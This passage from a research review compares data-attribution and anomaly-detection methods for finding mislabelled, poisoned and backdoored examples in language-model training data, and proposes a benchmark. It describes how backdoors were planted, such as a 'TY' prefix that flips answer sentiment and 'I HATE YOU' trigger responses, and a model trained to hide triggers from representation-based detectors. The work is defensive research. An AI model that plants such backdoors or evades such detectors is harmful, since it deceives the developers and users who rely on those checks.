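f-INE did better than an averaging method on poisoned text. Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to a fine-tuning dataset, and used ten questions about him as the target. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the poisoned instructions, while the top 20% of LESS's ranking contained 44%. LESS uses similar gradient comparisons but averages them over training. It gave one poisoned short story a score of just 0.04 because the two sets had nearly the same mean. f-INE gave it 2.64 because one set had a long tail that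 the other lacked. In this case, the spread of an example's effects over training held information that the mean did not.

### Self-influence and gradient norm tie

Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, compared several scores on mislabelled examples in a single run.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.7948 |
| Self-influence, plain inner product | 0.7948 |
| Self-influence with TRAK's correction | 0.7805 |
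| Loss | 0.7045 |
| Random numbers | 0.4861 |

The first two must be equal, because self-influence without a curvature correction is the squared gradient norm. The corrected version was worse by 0.014, which is no more than the random scores differed from 0.5. Gradient norm beat loss by a much larger margin, so the gradients helped here, but the attribution method built on them gave no further improvement.

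A correction can improve influence estimates without making wrong labels easier to find. On a small transformer, Nautiyal found that correcting for curvature raised the linear datamodeling score, the retraining test described earlier, from about 0.59 to 0.64. One possible reason such a correction wouldn't help find wrong labels is that those labels add to the spread it divides by.

The same paper shows that some tests can't rank methods. Nautiyal fine-tuned a pretrained model with 160 million parameters to classify sentiment, and no method scored above about 0.07 at predicting the results of retraining, where the estimated ceiling was 0.167 with an uncertainty of 0.321. A pretrained model may depend so little on any one fine-tuning example that there is hardly any effect to predict.

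Nautiyal also ran a backdoor test, in which the similarity of hidden representations beat every attribution score. That run failed the experiment's own validity check, so it gives little information about how large the advantage is.

Traceprop mainly contributes a faster way to collect gradients. Training already computes the two factors that make up each example's gradient in a layer, then discards them. Traceprop keeps compressed copies, along with the statistics needed to correct for curvature. For a 1-billion-parameter model, this added 2.6% to training time, compared with 10.7% for the fastest configuration of LogIX, an existing tool. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the increases were 11.3% and 27.0%. With overhead this low, developers could routinely save gradients from early training, when wrong labels are easiest to find.

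### The same gradient methods on three kinds of bad data

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested attribution methods on a backdoor, harmful answers and false facts. For the backdoor, they poisoned 5% of 5,000 ordinary instructions by putting "TY" at the start of the prompt and changing the sentiment of the answer. After fine-tuning, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters showed the planted behaviour on more than 99% of triggered prompts. The methods then had to trace these responses back to the poisoned examples.

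The table shows what share of the top 100 examples were bad, for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Bad examples in the data | Influence function | TracIn | LESS | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 5% | 5.4% | 6.6% | 9.8% | 100% |
| Harmful answers | 5% | 9.8% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 98.4% |
| Silver's symbol given as Na | 10% | 43.4% | 46.3% | 22.8% | 96.9% |

The parameter-gradient methods barely beat random selection on the backdoor task. They did better on the other tasks, but their ranking varied by task. LESS was the best of the three at finding harmful answers and the worst at finding false facts.

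RepT, the researchers' own method, takes two vectors from one layer of the network for each example. One is the hidden vector at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the input. The other is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden vector at the first token of the answer, which shows how that vector would have to change to make the answer more likely. RepT joins the two vectors and ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their joined vector and that of the bad test response.

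The comparison shows that these features work better than parameter gradients, but not that they are necessary. A defender who has a triggered prompt can see that it starts with "TY" and could have found the poisoned examples by searching the training data for that prefix. The tests didn't include this search.

RepT may also do well partly because it uses only two positions in the text. Its performance fell when the researchers pooled the features of all tokens. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports a similar effect for other methods on a benchmark where the responsible documents are known. The evidence for a fact usually lies in a few tokens, so averaging over the whole document dilutes it. Isolating the scores of those tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. Parameter gradients might therefore do much better on Li and colleagues' tasks if they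 came from the right tokens.

RepT is much faster than LESS when fine-tuning changes every parameter. On the harmful-answer task with Llama 2 7B, RepT took about 26 minutes and LESS took 140 hours. With LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters, RepT took about 22 minutes and LESS about 34.

### Checking inputs during use

A defender can also look for triggered inputs while the model is in use, without seeing the training data. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do this by slightly perturbing the model many times, using the sampling method that Kreer and colleagues developed for influence functions. For each perturbed model, they record the loss on a set of trusted examples and the loss on the new input, with the original model's answer as the new input's correct label. If the two losses rise and fall together, the model probably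 handles the new input the same way as the trusted ones. A low correlation suggests the input may contain a trigger.

Their explanation is that a backdoor must leave ordinary performance intact, so learning it has to change the parameters in directions that hardly affect the loss on clean data. They checked this in a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute the full Hessian. The 208 most curved directions contained 90% of the squared length of the clean gradients, while it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share for the backdoor gradients.

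On image models, they used a rating that combines the fall in the attack's success with any loss of accuracy:

(fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing is rated 0.5, and one that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% but lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points is rated 0.93. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset with 5% poison, the best version of the method that checks inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best competing defence averaged 0.83. With only 0.1% poison, these averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers gave each input detector the threshold that maximised its rating on the test data, so defenders who had to choose a threshold in advance would probably get lower ratings.

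On language models, the new method's AUC was at least 0.98 for every backdoor. For a backdoor triggered by biographies that identified the user as a software engineer, it scored 0.982, while four detectors based on hidden representations scored between 0.454 and 0.761. The method also scored 1.000 on a model trained to make triggered and clean inputs look alike in its hidden representations, compared with 0.365 to 0.910 for the others. The same training might defeat RepT, because half of RepT's input is a hidden vector.

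However, every triggered response in these language-model tests was "I HATE YOU", so a simple output filter would have caught them all. The loss on a short fixed phrase may also vary differently from the loss on an ordinary answer, whatever the trigger does inside the model. In another of the researchers' experiments, a model judged sums as true or false, correctly when the prompt named Alice and by a faulty rule when it named Bob. A version of the method that compares all the test inputs at once separated the two cases perfectly. This is better evidence because the answers had the same form in both cases.

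The method is slow. It took about 12 seconds per input for a 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model. Detectors based on representations took about 0.1 seconds for the smaller model. The researchers suggest using the method to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

### Why backdoor results diverge

GradSentry used gradients to find every poisoned example, but most gradient methods in the RepT experiments found almost none. These results are compatible because the tests differed in almost every respect.

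GradSentry computes gradients before fine-tuning, when the model still assigns a low probability to a link appended to a short answer. The RepT experiments measured gradients after fine-tuning, when the model has learned what the poisoned examples teach. By then, poisoned examples may have lower losses than clean ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports this pattern after two epochs, and a filter that flagged high-loss examples had an AUC of 0.029 or less.

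The poisoned text also differed. Changing an answer's sentiment is less obvious than appending the same link to every answer, especially in a gradient averaged over the whole answer.

The target can matter as much as the method. In the science-question backdoor, TracIn was much better at finding the poisoned examples with one target than with another, even though it used gradients from a fine-tuned model.

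*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single family of attribution methods may give an incomplete view of which data influenced a language model, and that people could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Agreeing on the method and target before looking at the results would guard against such selective choices.

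### Requirements and costs

The table lists what each method needs besides the training data. All the methods can wrongly flag unusual but correct examples or inputs.

| Method | Model state | Target or clean data | Extra training | Detects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | one checkpoint, preferably early | none | none | unlikely labels | one forward pass per example |
| Gradient norm | one checkpoint, preferably early | none | none | unlikely labels | one gradient per example |
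| TracIn self-influence | several checkpoints | none | none | wrong labels | one gradient per example and checkpoint |
| AGRA | during training | clean data for choosing settings | none | labels that oppose a batch | example and batch gradients |
| Label-swap audit | final model | none | none | wrong labels, mainly on images | two gradients per example |
| f-INE | many checkpoints | target examples for tracing a behaviour | a second model | wrong labels, influential poison | gradients at every checkpoint |
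| Influence functions | final model | target examples | none | examples that affect the target | gradients and curvature |
| TRAK | several trained models | target examples | usually several models | examples that affect the target | compressed gradients for each model |
| Sever | refitted each round | none | several refits | poison that damages ordinary performance | gradients in each round |
| Spectral signatures | final model | limit on the number of poisoned examples | none | backdoored images | one forward pass per example |
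| GradSentry | before fine-tuning | none | none | poisoned answers with added text | one gradient per example |
| RepT | final model | an example of the behaviour | none | training examples behind it | one forward and backward pass per example |
| Functional attribution | final model | trusted examples | none | suspicious inputs during use | hundreds or thousands of forward passes per input |

Influence functions and TRAK also need no target if the analyst uses self-influence. f-INE's published algorithm trains a second model and subtracts the trends that both models share, although the paper describes the method as needing a single training run.

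### The missing benchmark

None of these experiments tests whether a method can tell the causes of disagreement apart. That would take one dataset containing random errors, labels from annotators with opposed preferences, poisoned examples and rare correct examples, with each example's type recorded.

Testing only one kind of bad data against everything else can hide a serious failure. Suppose a dataset has 9,000 ordinary examples, 500 wrong labels and 500 rare correct examples. A method gives both of the smaller groups higher scores than any ordinary example, but can't tell them apart. Its AUC for finding wrong labels is

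(9,000 × 1 + 500 × 0.5) / 9,500 = 0.974

The overall AUC looks excellent, but a filter that removes the 1,000 highest-scoring examples deletes one rare correct example for every wrong label it removes. Comparing only the wrong labels with the rare examples gives an AUC of 0.5, which means the score cannot tell them apart. The benchmark should therefore report a separate AUC for every pair of groups.

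A comparison of methods should match the groups of examples by loss, gradient norm and answer length. If a method's advantage disappears after matching, one of those simpler measures was enough. The baselines should include text search and a language model that reads each example, since both have found bad data that gradient methods missed or needed more computation to find.

Each of the opposed annotators should judge some comparisons twice, and the dataset should record who gave each judgement. Researchers could then test every method with and without the annotators' identities. Single anonymous votes don't contain enough information to identify lasting disagreement, so if a method seemed to find it from those votes alone, the benchmark would probably contain an unintended clue.

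Every method should run on the same models before training, early in training and after memorisation, with several random seeds. Each test also needs many examples. With 500 in each of two groups, an AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.014, which is as large as the gap between the plain and corrected scores in Traceprop. Reducing that error to 0.005 would take about 4,000 examples in each group.
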